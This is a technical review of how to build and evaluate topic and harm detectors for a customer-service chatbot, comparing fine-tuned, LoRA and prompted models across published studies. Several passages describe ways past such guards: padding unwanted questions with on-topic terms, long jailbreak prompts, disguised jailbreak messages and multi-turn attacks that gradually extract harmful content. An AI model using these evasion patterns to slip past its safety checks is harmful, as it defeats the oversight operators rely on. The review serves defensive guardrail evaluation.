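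A detector that never flags anything classifies all 154 acceptable messages correctly, so its accuracy is 154/200 = 77%. Its precision for the acceptable class is also 77% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 2 · 0.77 · 1 / (0.77 + 1) = 0.87. Its F1 for the off-topic class is zero, so the average of the two is 0.435, which rounds to 0.44. The untrained model scores exactly the same, and GPT-5.2 scores barely higher.

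The small model caught none of the off-topic messages before training and 22 of 46 after it. The choice of test messages can't explain a gain this large, but the exact recall is much less certain. Measured recall is 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 62%. The false-positive rate is about 16%, with an interval of 11% to 22%. These figures come from one chatbot, and the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

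The trained model would not be good enough for the insurer at this threshold. In a week, it would catch about 96 of the 200 off-topic messages and wrongly flag about 1,530 acceptable ones, so only 6% of its flags would be correct. At a higher threshold, it would wrongly flag fewer messages but also catch fewer off-topic ones.

GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than chance, flagging about 4% of the off-topic messages and 8% of the acceptable ones. This is strange, because a model that strong can usually tell a question about cash management from one about something else. Perhaps its prompt described a different boundary from the one the human labelers used, or perhaps the off-topic messages were so close to the topic that only the bank's staff would recognise them as off-topic. To avoid bias, Lakara and colleagues had another language model write the prompt. An operator would normally test the prompt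 on a few messages and correct it, so the comparison probably understates what GPT-5.2 could do.

The same method worked much better for a second JPMorgan application, a search engine for financial reports. There the classifier had to detect prompt injections, which are messages that try to override a chatbot's instructions. After training on 1,000 queries, Gemma 3 1B had a macro F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2. The weak result on topics therefore doesn't reflect a general limit of small models. Prompt injections may be easier to detect, since many contain obvious commands, and this classifier also had twice as much training data.

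Mazza and Levi compared trained and prompted models on four custom policy tasks. Two use rules from DynaBench, one on how to respond to a user who keeps repeating a message and one against disclosing employees' GPS coordinates. The third checks whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions. The fourth checks whether a text contains health advice, which is similar to enforcing the insurer's ban on medical advice. Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 training examples for each task with GPT-5-mini. The table shows accuracy on the human-curated test sets of 112 to 200 cases each.

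| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 93% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, prompted | 48% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 92% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 90% | 82% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
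| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |
| Glider | 57% | 57% | 65% | 65% |

Fine-tuning improved GPT-4.1-nano by 9 to 45 points. The fine-tuned model's lead over the best prompted model on each task was only zero to four points, and differences that small could be due to chance in tests of this size. Its main advantage is consistency. GPT-5-mini did well on three tasks but poorly on health advice, and GPT-4.1 fell behind on plans, while the fine-tuned model was at or near the top on every task.

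The smallest model in Mazza and Levi's table, a fine-tuned 3B model, scored 79% on health advice, six points below GPT-4.1 and one point below GPT-4.1-nano without fine-tuning. It is an exception to their claim that their fine-tuned models consistently beat the prompted ones.

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano also beat GPT-5-mini by 16 points on health advice, although GPT-5-mini had written all its training data. Writing a text to fit a chosen label, with two judges to check it, may be easier than labeling an arbitrary text. The 20 sample texts also came from the same benchmark as the test, so the training data could match the benchmark's style.

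This task tests whether a text gives health advice, so it would help the insurer check its chatbot's replies more than detect unwanted questions from customers. The results also include only accuracy, which isn't enough to calculate precision on the insurer's traffic. On a separate synthetic test that a person had checked, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano scored 99% for health advice, ten points higher than on the human-curated test.

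Zaera and colleagues tested their method on data from an assistant that handles tens of thousands of messages a day. They had labeled 6,492 real messages with 42 purposes. Llama 3.1 8B with only a prompt caught 40% of the out-of-scope messages. After LoRA training on five messages for each purpose, it caught 70%, while precision stayed at 51%. Its accuracy in recognising the purposes of acceptable messages also rose from 77% to 86%.

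The training that brought this improvement also lowered accuracy on acceptable messages in two of three public datasets of messages to retail and gaming chatbots. Accuracy fell from 81% to 74% for one retailer and from 60% to 55% for the gaming company, but hardly changed for the other retailer. The training made the model more likely to answer "out of scope", sometimes to messages it had previously handled correctly.

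Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off on Reddit in *SLM-Mod*. They trained models of 8 to 12 billion parameters to predict which comments the moderators of 15 discussion forums had removed, using 8,000 comments from each forum. The best model was right 77.9% of the time on average, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o given the forum's rules in its prompt. Adding two or four examples to GPT-4o's prompt helped only a little.

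The trained models caught many more of the removed comments, but a prompted model had the highest precision in 14 of the 15 forums. In the balanced test, the best trained model flagged about 22% of acceptable comments. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of Reddit comments are antisocial, and at that rate only about one in six of the model's flags would be correct. Part of the difference between the trained and prompted models may come from how readily they flag comments, which a different threshold could change.

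Models trained on moderators' decisions also learn rules that are hard to find written down. On r/changemyview, people post a "delta" symbol to credit someone with changing their mind. The trained models flagged some comments that contained little more than this symbol, though the moderators had left them up. Zhan and colleagues found nearly identical comments among the removed ones in the training data, and concluded that the models were right and the moderators had missed a few. The insurer's staff would probably label some borderline messages just as inconsistently.

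### Against general guard models

In Mazza and Levi's test, the custom classifiers did better than both general guards, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Glider (a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate text against many criteria). Even the fine-tuned 3B model matched or beat both guards on every task, although its lead over gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was at most four points on the human-curated tests.

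OpenAI acknowledges in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still be more accurate than its own gpt-oss-safeguard reading a policy. It suggests that training such a classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks.

Local language can matter as much as local rules. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government uses to detect harmful content. Many Singaporeans write in Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese, Malay and other languages. Tan and colleagues trained a small network of 0.85 million parameters on top of OpenAI's embedding model, which they left unchanged. The table shows F1 scores on RabakBench, a test of harmful content from Singapore, and on two general English datasets.

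| Detector | RabakBench, Singlish | RabakBench, Tamil | BeaverTails | OpenAI's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | – | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 64.0 | 7.4 | 65.4 | 77.1 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 51.3 | 74.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.6 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 77.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55.2 | 47.3 | 68.2 | 82.2 |

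LionGuard 2 beat every general guard by more than 18 points on RabakBench's Singlish text, but it scored lowest on OpenAI's English dataset. Some of its lead on Singlish comes from RabakBench using the same list of harms that LionGuard 2 was trained on. The general guards were trained on other lists, which Tan and colleagues had to match to RabakBench's.

Definitions are only part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues also trained the same network on different parts of their data. The average F1 was 80.3 with only real Singaporean comments, 45.3 with only public English data that a language model had relabeled for the project, and 81.5 with both. The final training set has about five times as many local comments as public English texts, so quantity may have contributed to the gap between the first two scores.

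Synthetic local data was less successful. When Tan and colleagues added machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to the Singlish ones, the F1 on RabakBench's Tamil test fell from 50.9 to 23.1. They suspect that the translations lost much of what made the originals offensive. An insurer whose customers write in several languages should therefore be wary of assuming that the labels on its English training messages still fit after translation.

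All the labels in these LionGuard tests mark harm. The same approach could work for topics, since a pet insurer's customers also use different words from a bank's, but the gain might be much larger or smaller.

### Against adapters trained on the same data

An operator with labeled messages could use them to train either a small separate classifier or a guardrail adapter. Published comparisons offer little help with this choice. Alderete and colleagues point out that these comparisons usually change several things at once, including the base model, the training data and the form of the verdict. Any of these could explain why LoRA guards do better or worse than other guards.

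A pilot by Tan and colleagues comes closer to a fair test. They trained Llama Guard 3 8B with LoRA on about 31,000 Singlish sentences and compared it with a small network that used OpenAI's embeddings. On their own test set, the small network had an F1 of 82.9 and the LoRA model had 82.1. On RabakBench's Singlish messages, the LoRA model scored higher, with 89.8 to the small network's 85.8. The LoRA model took 16 hours to train on an Nvidia A100, and the small network took 60 seconds on an ordinary processor.

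The larger model may therefore have done better on messages from a different source, but the two were equally good on messages like their training data. The T5 classifier that matched LoRA-Guard on ToxicChat fits this pattern. But both comparisons use harm labels. Also, the LoRA version of Llama Guard is not a guardrail adapter, because Llama Guard doesn't write a chatbot's replies.

There is no direct comparison of the two approaches for topics. The insurer could reasonably start with a small classifier, because it can train one in minutes and see whether the errors are acceptable. An adapter would be worth trying if the classifier kept failing on near misses.

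### How much training data is enough?

The smallest training set here is from a Japanese study, *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, by Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi. They wanted to keep unrelated questions away from a chatbot about export controls. They had 86 relevant questions, written by an expert who regularly advises researchers, and added 86 from a collection designed to test whether models refuse inappropriate requests.

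They built two detectors from these questions. One averages the embeddings of the 86 relevant questions and rejects a new message if its cosine similarity to the average is too low. It uses the unwanted questions only to set this threshold. The other, a support vector machine, uses both kinds of question to find the boundary that best separates them.

Rzepka and colleagues then tried to get unwanted questions past the detectors by putting one to five export-control terms in front of each question. The table shows the share of 336 such questions that each detector rejected, for five embedding models.

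| Embedding model | Average, one term | Average, five terms | Support vector machine, one term | Support vector machine, five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Multilingual Gemma 2 | 98.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 51.5% |
| Japanese BERT | 71.4% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 64.3% |
| BGE-M3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 97.0% | 70.2% |
| Sentence-BERT | 78.0% | 19.6% | 89.3% | 56.6% |
| Multilingual E5 Large | 55.1% | 8.9% | 98.2% | 68.5% |

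The paper's conclusion that the average is more robust holds only for the largest embedding model. With the other four models, the support vector machine rejected more questions at both one term and five terms.

Even the perfect scores are hard to interpret, because the study tested only unwanted questions. With the largest model, adding more export-control terms made the average slightly more likely to reject a question. Rzepka and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector recognises a diluted question, but it might also reject a real customer's question that names several controlled products. They set the threshold on the training questions, so the study did not measure how many new relevant questions the detector would reject.

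The other studies used more examples. The table also shows where their test data came from.

| Study | Training examples | Test data | What the labels mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rzepka and colleagues | 172 | Questions written to test refusals | A mixture of harm and topic |
| Zaera and colleagues | About 210 messages, each used twice | Real users' messages | Scope |
| Lakara and colleagues | 500, half of them synthetic | Real users' messages | Topic |
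| Mazza and Levi | 1,000 per policy, all synthetic | Existing benchmarks, with added human-labeled and synthetic cases | Custom policies |
| Zhan and colleagues | 8,000 per forum | Real users' comments | Moderators' decisions |
| Tan and colleagues | 26,207 | Online comments and several benchmarks | Harm |

A few hundred examples clearly improved results on real users' messages but did not produce a precise detector. Both results with scope or topic labels had a precision of only about 50%, even though the test data had far more off-topic messages than the insurer would receive. For comparison, Alderete and colleagues report that widely used open guard models were trained on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples, but those models have to learn many categories of harm.

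The variety of examples may matter as much as their number. Mazza and Levi found that accuracy rose, quickly at first and then more slowly, as they drew examples from more kinds of case. A thousand rewordings of a request for knee exercises would improve the insurer's classifier less than a smaller set that also covered medicines, diets and test results.

Real off-topic messages take a long time to collect when they are rare. If 2% of messages are off-topic, the insurer would have to read about 12,500 random messages to find 250. Generated messages can fill most of the training set, so the insurer could save its first real ones for the test set, where generated messages are most misleading.

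## How much does the training method matter?

The insurer's choice of training method depends partly on whether it wants a guardrail adapter or a separate classifier. A guardrail adapter has to leave the chat model's weights unchanged, which rules out full fine-tuning. It also has to start from the chat model, whereas a separate classifier can start from any model. Apart from these two constraints, using an adapter rather than a separate classifier doesn't affect accuracy. If the insurer loaded the same LoRA weights into its chat model and into a second copy of that model, both would classify the same text identically. An adapter's accuracy therefore depends on whether LoRA is a good way to train a classifier and whether a chat model is a good starting point.

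### Comparisons that change everything at once

Most published tests compare finished detectors that differ in several ways. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) tested small classifiers against Llama Guard 4 on harmful content. A classifier with 150 million parameters had an F1 of 0.547, compared with 0.385 for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. The classifier was also up to 187 times faster.

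This helps an operator choose between those two products, but it doesn't explain why their results differ. The small classifier has a classification head, while Llama Guard 4 generates its verdict as text, and the two were also trained on different data. Jeon and colleagues trained their classifiers on the majority vote of seven automated judges, two of which follow the rules of the two benchmarks used in the test. If Llama Guard 4 had been trained on the same labels, it might have done as well or better.

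Apple's matched comparison avoids most of these problems, because it trained the guards and built-in detectors on the same labels. But Apple used LoRA to train all the full-size guards, so it didn't test how much the training method matters.

### A controlled comparison

Alderete and colleagues changed one factor at a time. They work at Fiddler, which sells guardrails built on its own fine-tuned models and so has an interest in how such models perform. But several of the results are unfavorable to small fine-tuned models, and the researchers decided on their main analyses before the training runs. The task was to label users' messages as safe or unsafe, so none of the results below measures topic detection.

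The first factor was the type of model. Chat models are decoders, in which each token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, in which each token's hidden state can depend on the whole text. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built matched pairs of the two types, called Ettin, with the same training data and recipe. Alderete and colleagues used the pair with 400 million parameters.

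The second factor was the training method. Full fine-tuning updated all 396 million weights, while LoRA trained about 8.1 million, with a rank of 16. The researchers used a variant that divides by the square root of the rank:

W′ = W + (α/√r) · BA.

With α = 64, the multiplier is 64/4 = 16, compared with 4 under the usual formula. The variant keeps training from slowing down at higher ranks.

The third factor was the form of the output: a classification head, a written verdict, or a written verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The encoder can't write text, so it had only the classification head. This made eight combinations, six with the decoder and two with the encoder. Alderete and colleagues trained each one 15 times with different seeds, except for the two with reasons, which have nine usable runs each. All the experiments cost $88.60 in rented computing time.

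### Problems in the training data

The training data came from Aegis 2.0, a collection of chatbot messages labeled by people. Besides the overlap between its training and test portions, Alderete and colleagues found that 990 of its 33,416 rows contain only the word "REDACTED" and a pointer to another dataset. One of the two training files has 5,000 rows that repeat 3,363 unsafe messages from the other, some of them more than once. This raises the unsafe share of the training data from 51% to 59%. Another 165 messages appear in the training data labeled both safe and unsafe.

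The researchers removed the redacted rows, one empty message and the duplicated test messages, leaving 29,095 training rows and 1,709 test messages. They kept the file of repeated unsafe messages, which may have made the detectors flag messages too often.

Apple's detectors and LR-Guard were also tested on Aegis 2.0. The overlap affects about 11% of the released test messages, so their scores could be slightly too high if the researchers didn't remove it.

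### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The table shows balanced accuracy on the Aegis 2.0 test messages. The last column gives full fine-tuning's lead in percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval.

| Model and output | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | 82.6% | 84.6% | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.0) |
| Decoder, classification head | 78.0% | 80.8% | 2.8 (1.9 to 3.6) |
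| Decoder, written verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% | 2.7 (1.6 to 3.7) |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7% | 82.6% | −0.1 (−1.3 to 1.1) |
| Encoder, tuned learning rates | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.4 (−0.8 to 0.0) |

Alderete and colleagues decided in advance to call the methods equivalent only if the whole interval lay within two points of zero. The first three comparisons fail this test, and the last two pass. With either method, it made little difference whether the decoder used a classification head or generated its answer as text.

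The first four rows use learning rates taken from earlier research. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, so a model learns slowly if the rate is too low and can overshoot if it is too high. The researchers then tried six rates for each method on the encoder, from one eighth to five times the preset rate, and measured accuracy on separate validation messages.

| Multiple of the preset rate | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
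|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| 1/4 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

Both methods did best at a quarter of their preset rates. At the preset rates, full fine-tuning lost almost nothing, but LoRA lost more than three points. LoRA's results on the test messages also varied more at its preset rate, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 0.7 at the lower rate. Testing only the preset rates would have made LoRA look like the weaker method.

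Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports a similar result for much larger language models. With the best learning rate for each condition, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, the same ratio that Alderete and colleagues found. Thinking Machines also found that LoRA does worse if it adapts only the attention matrices, and that it sometimes loses more accuracy than full fine-tuning when each training step uses a large batch of examples.

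Tuning can also change how LoRA methods compare. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that several LoRA variants proposed as improvements had no consistent advantage over the original once each method's learning rate was well tuned.

But tuning doesn't always close the gap with full fine-tuning. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) reports that separate learning rates narrowed the gap but didn't close it when LoRA trained fewer parameters. Its experiments included a small image model, so they are further from topic detection than the Fiddler study.

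Detectors trained with LoRA and full fine-tuning can differ even when they are equally accurate. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave very different patterns in the weights. This could matter when an operator updates a detector. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard model that researchers retrained to stop 10 new kinds of attack. Both methods had a median success rate of 100% against the attacks, but LoRA kept a median F1 of 85% on familiar messages, compared with 80% for full fine-tuning. If the same holds for topics, an insurer that adds a new banned subject might lose less accuracy on the old ones with LoRA.

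### Encoders against decoders

With full fine-tuning and a classification head, the encoder beat the decoder by 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 4.4). Weller and colleagues also found that encoders were better at classification and decoders at generating text.

The encoder's lead was larger with less training data. When both were trained on 4,000 rows, the encoder scored 81.1% and the decoder 73.7%, a gap of 7.4 points. An insurer with only a few hundred labeled messages might benefit even more from an encoder, although Alderete and colleagues didn't test training sets that small.

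The comparison closest to the insurer's choice is between a fully fine-tuned encoder, used as a separate classifier, and a decoder trained with LoRA, used as a guardrail adapter. At the preset learning rates, the encoder scored 6.6 points higher. The type of model accounted for 3.9 points of the gap and the training method for 2.8 (the sum differs because of rounding). Better tuning might remove much of the gap due to training method, but the researchers didn't search for the best learning rate for the decoder's classification head.

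A small encoder still might not beat an adapter on the insurer's chat model. The two Ettin models are the same size, but a chat model with eight billion parameters is 20 times as large. The extra size might make up for the disadvantage of being a decoder.

### Training on reasons

Adding a reason to each training example raised the LoRA decoder's balanced accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%. To get these reasons, the researchers gave each training message and its correct label to Ministral 3 8B, a general model from Mistral, and asked for one sentence explaining the label. The decoder then learned to write the verdict followed by this sentence.

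The reason can't influence the verdict when the detector is in use, because the verdict comes first. It can only help during training, where the model tries to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(tokenₜ | message, earlier tokens).

The sum covers every token the model must produce. A verdict alone is two tokens per example, the verdict word and an end marker. A verdict with a reason averages 37 tokens, so the model has much more to learn from each message.

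To test whether the extra length explained the gain, Alderete and colleagues replaced every reason with the same empty sentence of about average length. They also gave each message a reason written for a different message.

| What follows the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 66% |
| The same empty sentence every time | 78.2% | 58% |
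| Another message's reason, any label | 80.3% | 44% |
| Another message's reason, same label | 81.1% | 41% |
| The message's own reason | 82.7% | 29% |

The last column uses a separate set of harmless messages that look harmful. The empty sentence didn't improve balanced accuracy, so length alone can't explain the gain. The model learned that sentence within a few hundred steps. After that, it predicted each token with a probability close to 1, so the sentence added almost nothing to the loss. Reasons from other messages kept about half the gain, which suggests that varied text helps even when it doesn't fit the message. The rest depended on having the right reason.

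The four-point gain may be an overestimate. Halving the learning rate raised the score of the decoder trained on verdicts alone to 80.4%, which would cut the gain to 2.3 points. The researchers didn't try that rate on the decoder trained with reasons, which might also have improved. With full fine-tuning, reasons added only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

### Unfamiliar messages

Alderete and colleagues also tested the detectors on three datasets collected independently of Aegis 2.0. WildJailbreak contains synthetic messages, many of them disguised to get past safety training. ToxicChat contains messages from real users. OR-Bench mostly contains harmless messages that look harmful, such as a request for a film scene about a scientist's experiments. The table compares some of the trained models with Ministral 3 8B, which was given only a prompt. The first three columns of results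 show balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, harmless flagged | OR-Bench, harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27% | 93% |
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 38% | 89% |
| Decoder with classification head, full fine-tuning | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53% | 72% |
| Decoder with written verdict, LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66% | 82% |
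| Decoder with verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 8B, written verdict | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 3% | 95% |

All eight trained combinations beat the 8B model's written verdicts on Aegis 2.0, although some of the leads were small enough to be due to chance. On WildJailbreak, they all did worse, by 8 to 23 points. They flagged 27% to 66% of OR-Bench's harmless messages. The 8B model flagged 2% to 3% of them, depending on how it gave its answer, and still caught about 95% of the harmful ones.

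The shares of harmless messages flagged are averages over training runs that differed widely. The trained models also lost 8 to 23 points of balanced accuracy when the researchers put the Aegis 2.0 test messages in capitals.

The comparison doesn't show why the 8B model did better. The 8B model is 20 times larger and comes from another company, and its original training data may have included some of the test messages.

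Changing the threshold can't make up for poor ranking. If the insurer's detector gives "Will you pay for a dermatologist?" a higher score than "Do I need a dermatologist?", no threshold can pass the first and flag the second.

On OR-Bench, the 8B model had an AUC of 0.994, and the fully fine-tuned encoder, the best of the trained models with a classification head, had 0.918. On WildJailbreak, their AUCs were 0.903 and 0.773. When Alderete and colleagues set the encoder's threshold to catch as many harmful messages as the 8B model, the encoder flagged 30% of the harmless messages in OR-Bench and 20% of those in WildJailbreak, compared with 3% and 5% for the 8B model. They couldn't repeat this test with the trained models that write their verdicts, because those models don't produce a score.

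### What might carry over to topics

The result for LoRA and full fine-tuning seems the most likely to carry over, because it depends little on what the labels mean. Thinking Machines explains that LoRA falls behind when a dataset contains more information than the added weights can store. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so 29,095 labels contain at most 29,095 bits, far less than 8.1 million parameters can store. The insurer's few hundred labels would contain even less. The insurer should still try several learning rates, because the best one for a long training run may not suit a short one.

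**Reasons.** A good reason could draw the model's attention to the distinction the insurer cares about, such as that a customer is asking what the policy pays for and not which treatment to choose. But there is little evidence on topics, and it comes from guards that reason before the verdict. When Sreedhar and colleagues tested bans on financial and tax advice, training Llama 3.1 8B on reasons raised F1 from 0.836 to 0.855 for financial advice and left it almost unchanged for tax advice. With Google's smaller Gemma 3 4B, the results were worse:

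| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Reasons before the verdict | Financial advice | Tax advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | 0.823 | 0.874 |
| Reasons | Yes | 0.776 | 0.745 |
| Half with reasons, half without | No | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| Half with reasons, half without | Yes | 0.773 | 0.729 |

The last two rows show the same model with reasoning off and on. Training on reasons did no harm, but the model did worse when it wrote them before the verdict. Putting the reason after the verdict, as in the Fiddler study, would avoid this problem, and the operator could save time by stopping the model after the first word.

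**The prompted model's advantage** is the result least likely to carry over unchanged. A general model's training data includes a great deal about what counts as harmful, but not the insurer's rules. In the Fence study, GPT-5.2 with a prompt did no better than chance at recognising a bank's off-topic messages, and a small trained model beat it. The Fiddler study also provides weak evidence that the type of label matters. On a fourth dataset, whose labels mark jailbreak templates rather than harmful messages, the trained models ranked messages about as well as the 8B model or slightly better. However, about a third of those messages also appear in the Aegis 2.0 training data.

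Topic detectors may still raise false alarms as the trained models did. OR-Bench's harmless messages share words with harmful ones, much as questions about medical cover share words with requests for medical advice.

### An experiment with topic labels

A direct test would use one operator's real messages, labeled as acceptable or off-topic, to train four detectors:

- a LoRA adapter with a classification head on the operator's chat model
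- a fully fine-tuned copy of the same chat model
- a small, fully fine-tuned encoder
- a linear probe on the chat model's hidden states.

Comparing the adapter with the fully fine-tuned chat model would show the effect of the training method. Comparing that fine-tuned model with the encoder would show whether the operator's large chat model is a better starting point than a small encoder. The probe would show how much of the information was already in the hidden states. All four would need the same input, including the system prompt, and each would need its own search for the best learning rate. The researchers would train each one with at least five seeds, then test it on ordinary messages, near misses and messages from a later period. They should also include a large general model with a carefully written prompt.

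The hardest part would be finding enough real off-topic messages. In the Fiddler study, each run's balanced accuracy had a standard error of about 0.9 points on a test of 1,709 messages. A test of the same size, split equally between acceptable and off-topic messages, would need about 850 off-topic ones. If 2% of messages are off-topic, the insurer would have to label about 42,500 messages to find that many, which is a little over four weeks of its traffic.

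## Do the detectors stay accurate in live use?

A test before launch covers only the messages and the chat model that the insurer has at the time. Later, a customer may paste in a whole policy document, a conversation may run to twenty messages, or a supplier may replace the chat model. The insurer also has to keep its checks fast enough and their cost acceptable. Most of the research on these problems uses harm labels, so it shows how detectors can fail in live use but not how often a topic detector would fail.

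### Long messages

kNNGuard compares a message's hidden states with those of 100 stored examples, so anything that changes the hidden states can mislead it, including length. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* reports a test on Aegis 2.0, which has harm labels, with two chat models of about four billion parameters. Every stored example had at most 256 tokens. The table shows the AUC by length of the test message, averaged over the two chat models.

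| Score | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Small embedding model | – | 0.809 | 0.785 |
| Both combined | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.721 |

On the longest messages, the hidden-state score was little better than chance.

One cause is that hidden states shift as a text gets longer, because the last token's hidden state draws on all the tokens before it. kNNGuard rescales each new message using the average and spread of its short examples, so long messages end up far from every example, whatever their subject. The problem is made worse because a single hidden state has to represent thousands of tokens, so one unwanted sentence has little effect on it.

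The embedding model has a different weakness, since it processes only the first 256 tokens of a message. This had little effect on its results on Aegis 2.0, where the harmful subject usually ran through the whole message. It would matter more if an insurer's customer pasted in a policy and put the question at the end. The audit also used a dataset for detecting factual errors, in which a question and answer follow a passage. In every message there over 1,000 tokens, the limit cut off both the question and the answer.

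The hidden-state score recovered when the stored examples were similar in length to the new message and the system scored the message in windows. The system read the hidden state after every 256 tokens, scored each one, and averaged the two highest scores. If six windows score 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 0.8, whereas the average of all six is 0.4. Scoring in windows doesn't require another run of the chat model.

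| Setup for messages over 1,000 tokens | Hidden states | Embedding model | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Short and long examples in one set | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate set of long examples | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate set, windows and a larger embedding model | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

Mixing short and long examples in one set lowered accuracy on short messages, but keeping them in separate sets avoided this. Even after every improvement, the detector using hidden states did worse on long harmful messages than the small, separate embedding model with long examples, although the embedding model read only the start of each message.

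Windows could also cause false alarms in a topic detector. If a customer pastes in a hospital letter and asks whether the policy covers the treatment, the question is acceptable, but the two highest-scoring windows will probably be full of medical advice.

Long messages are a problem for separate detectors too. The Singapore cross-encoder, for example, accepts only 514 tokens. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested 22 guardrail setups on jailbreaks, including a set of long prompts. GPT-4o with a simple prompt had an F1 of 0.903 on a set of advanced jailbreaks but 0.463 on the long ones. Llama Guard scored 0.622 on the advanced set and 0.494 on the long one. The two sets may differ in more than length. Enkrypt AI's own service scored 1.000 on the long prompts, but the researchers work for Enkrypt AI and built that test set themselves.

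### Messages that depend on the conversation

A detector needs the earlier messages to judge a follow-up such as "What about the other knee?", which is acceptable after a question about insurance cover but unwanted after a request for exercises.

A hidden-state detector can get the context for free, because the chat model has already read the conversation. A separate classifier has to receive the earlier messages as input, which adds to its cost. If each exchange has m tokens and a guard rereads the whole conversation after each of n exchanges, it processes

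m + 2m + … + nm = m · n(n + 1) / 2 tokens.

If a guard rereads the whole conversation after each exchange, ten exchanges of m tokens each require it to read 55m tokens, compared with 10m if it reads each exchange only once. A guard can avoid some of this work by storing its earlier computations, but that takes memory.

In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) shortened conversations by removing the chatbot's replies and putting the user's messages into a single list, formatted with hyphens, with numbers or as a Python program. Kim used LoRA to train three guard models on 779 conversations, either in full or in one of these shorter formats, and tested them on 2,037 conversations in which a user gradually tries to get harmful content out of a chatbot. The table shows the share that each guard caught, averaged over three training runs.

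| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |

Compressing conversations with hyphens or numbers cut their average length from about 3,100 tokens to 175. This greatly improved Qwen3Guard in one format but made the other two guards worse in every format. Qwen3Guard's result also depends heavily on the format, since its recall fell by 60 percentage points when numbers replaced hyphens.

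The main test contained only attacks, so Qwen3Guard may have caught more of them partly because it flags more conversations in general. Kim measured false positives only for Llama Guard, on a smaller test with 93 harmless conversations. Llama Guard flagged 1% to 2% of these and caught 98% of the attacks. It caught only about 24% or less of the attacks on the main test, so the smaller test was a poor guide to how it would handle other conversations.

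Discarding the chatbot's replies could seriously harm topic detection. If the insurer's chatbot mistakenly offers to suggest exercises and the customer answers "Yes, please", only the chatbot's message shows what the customer wants. A compromise would be to keep the last reply and compress everything before it, but Kim didn't test this.

The chat model itself receives the full conversation, which can be a disadvantage. Lei and colleagues found that a chat model becomes more likely to answer an off-topic question once it has answered one already.

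### Updates to the chat model

An update can ruin a linear probe's threshold without affecting its ability to rank messages. The probe's score is w·h + b, where h is the hidden state. If an update adds the same list of numbers d to every hidden state, the score becomes

w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d.

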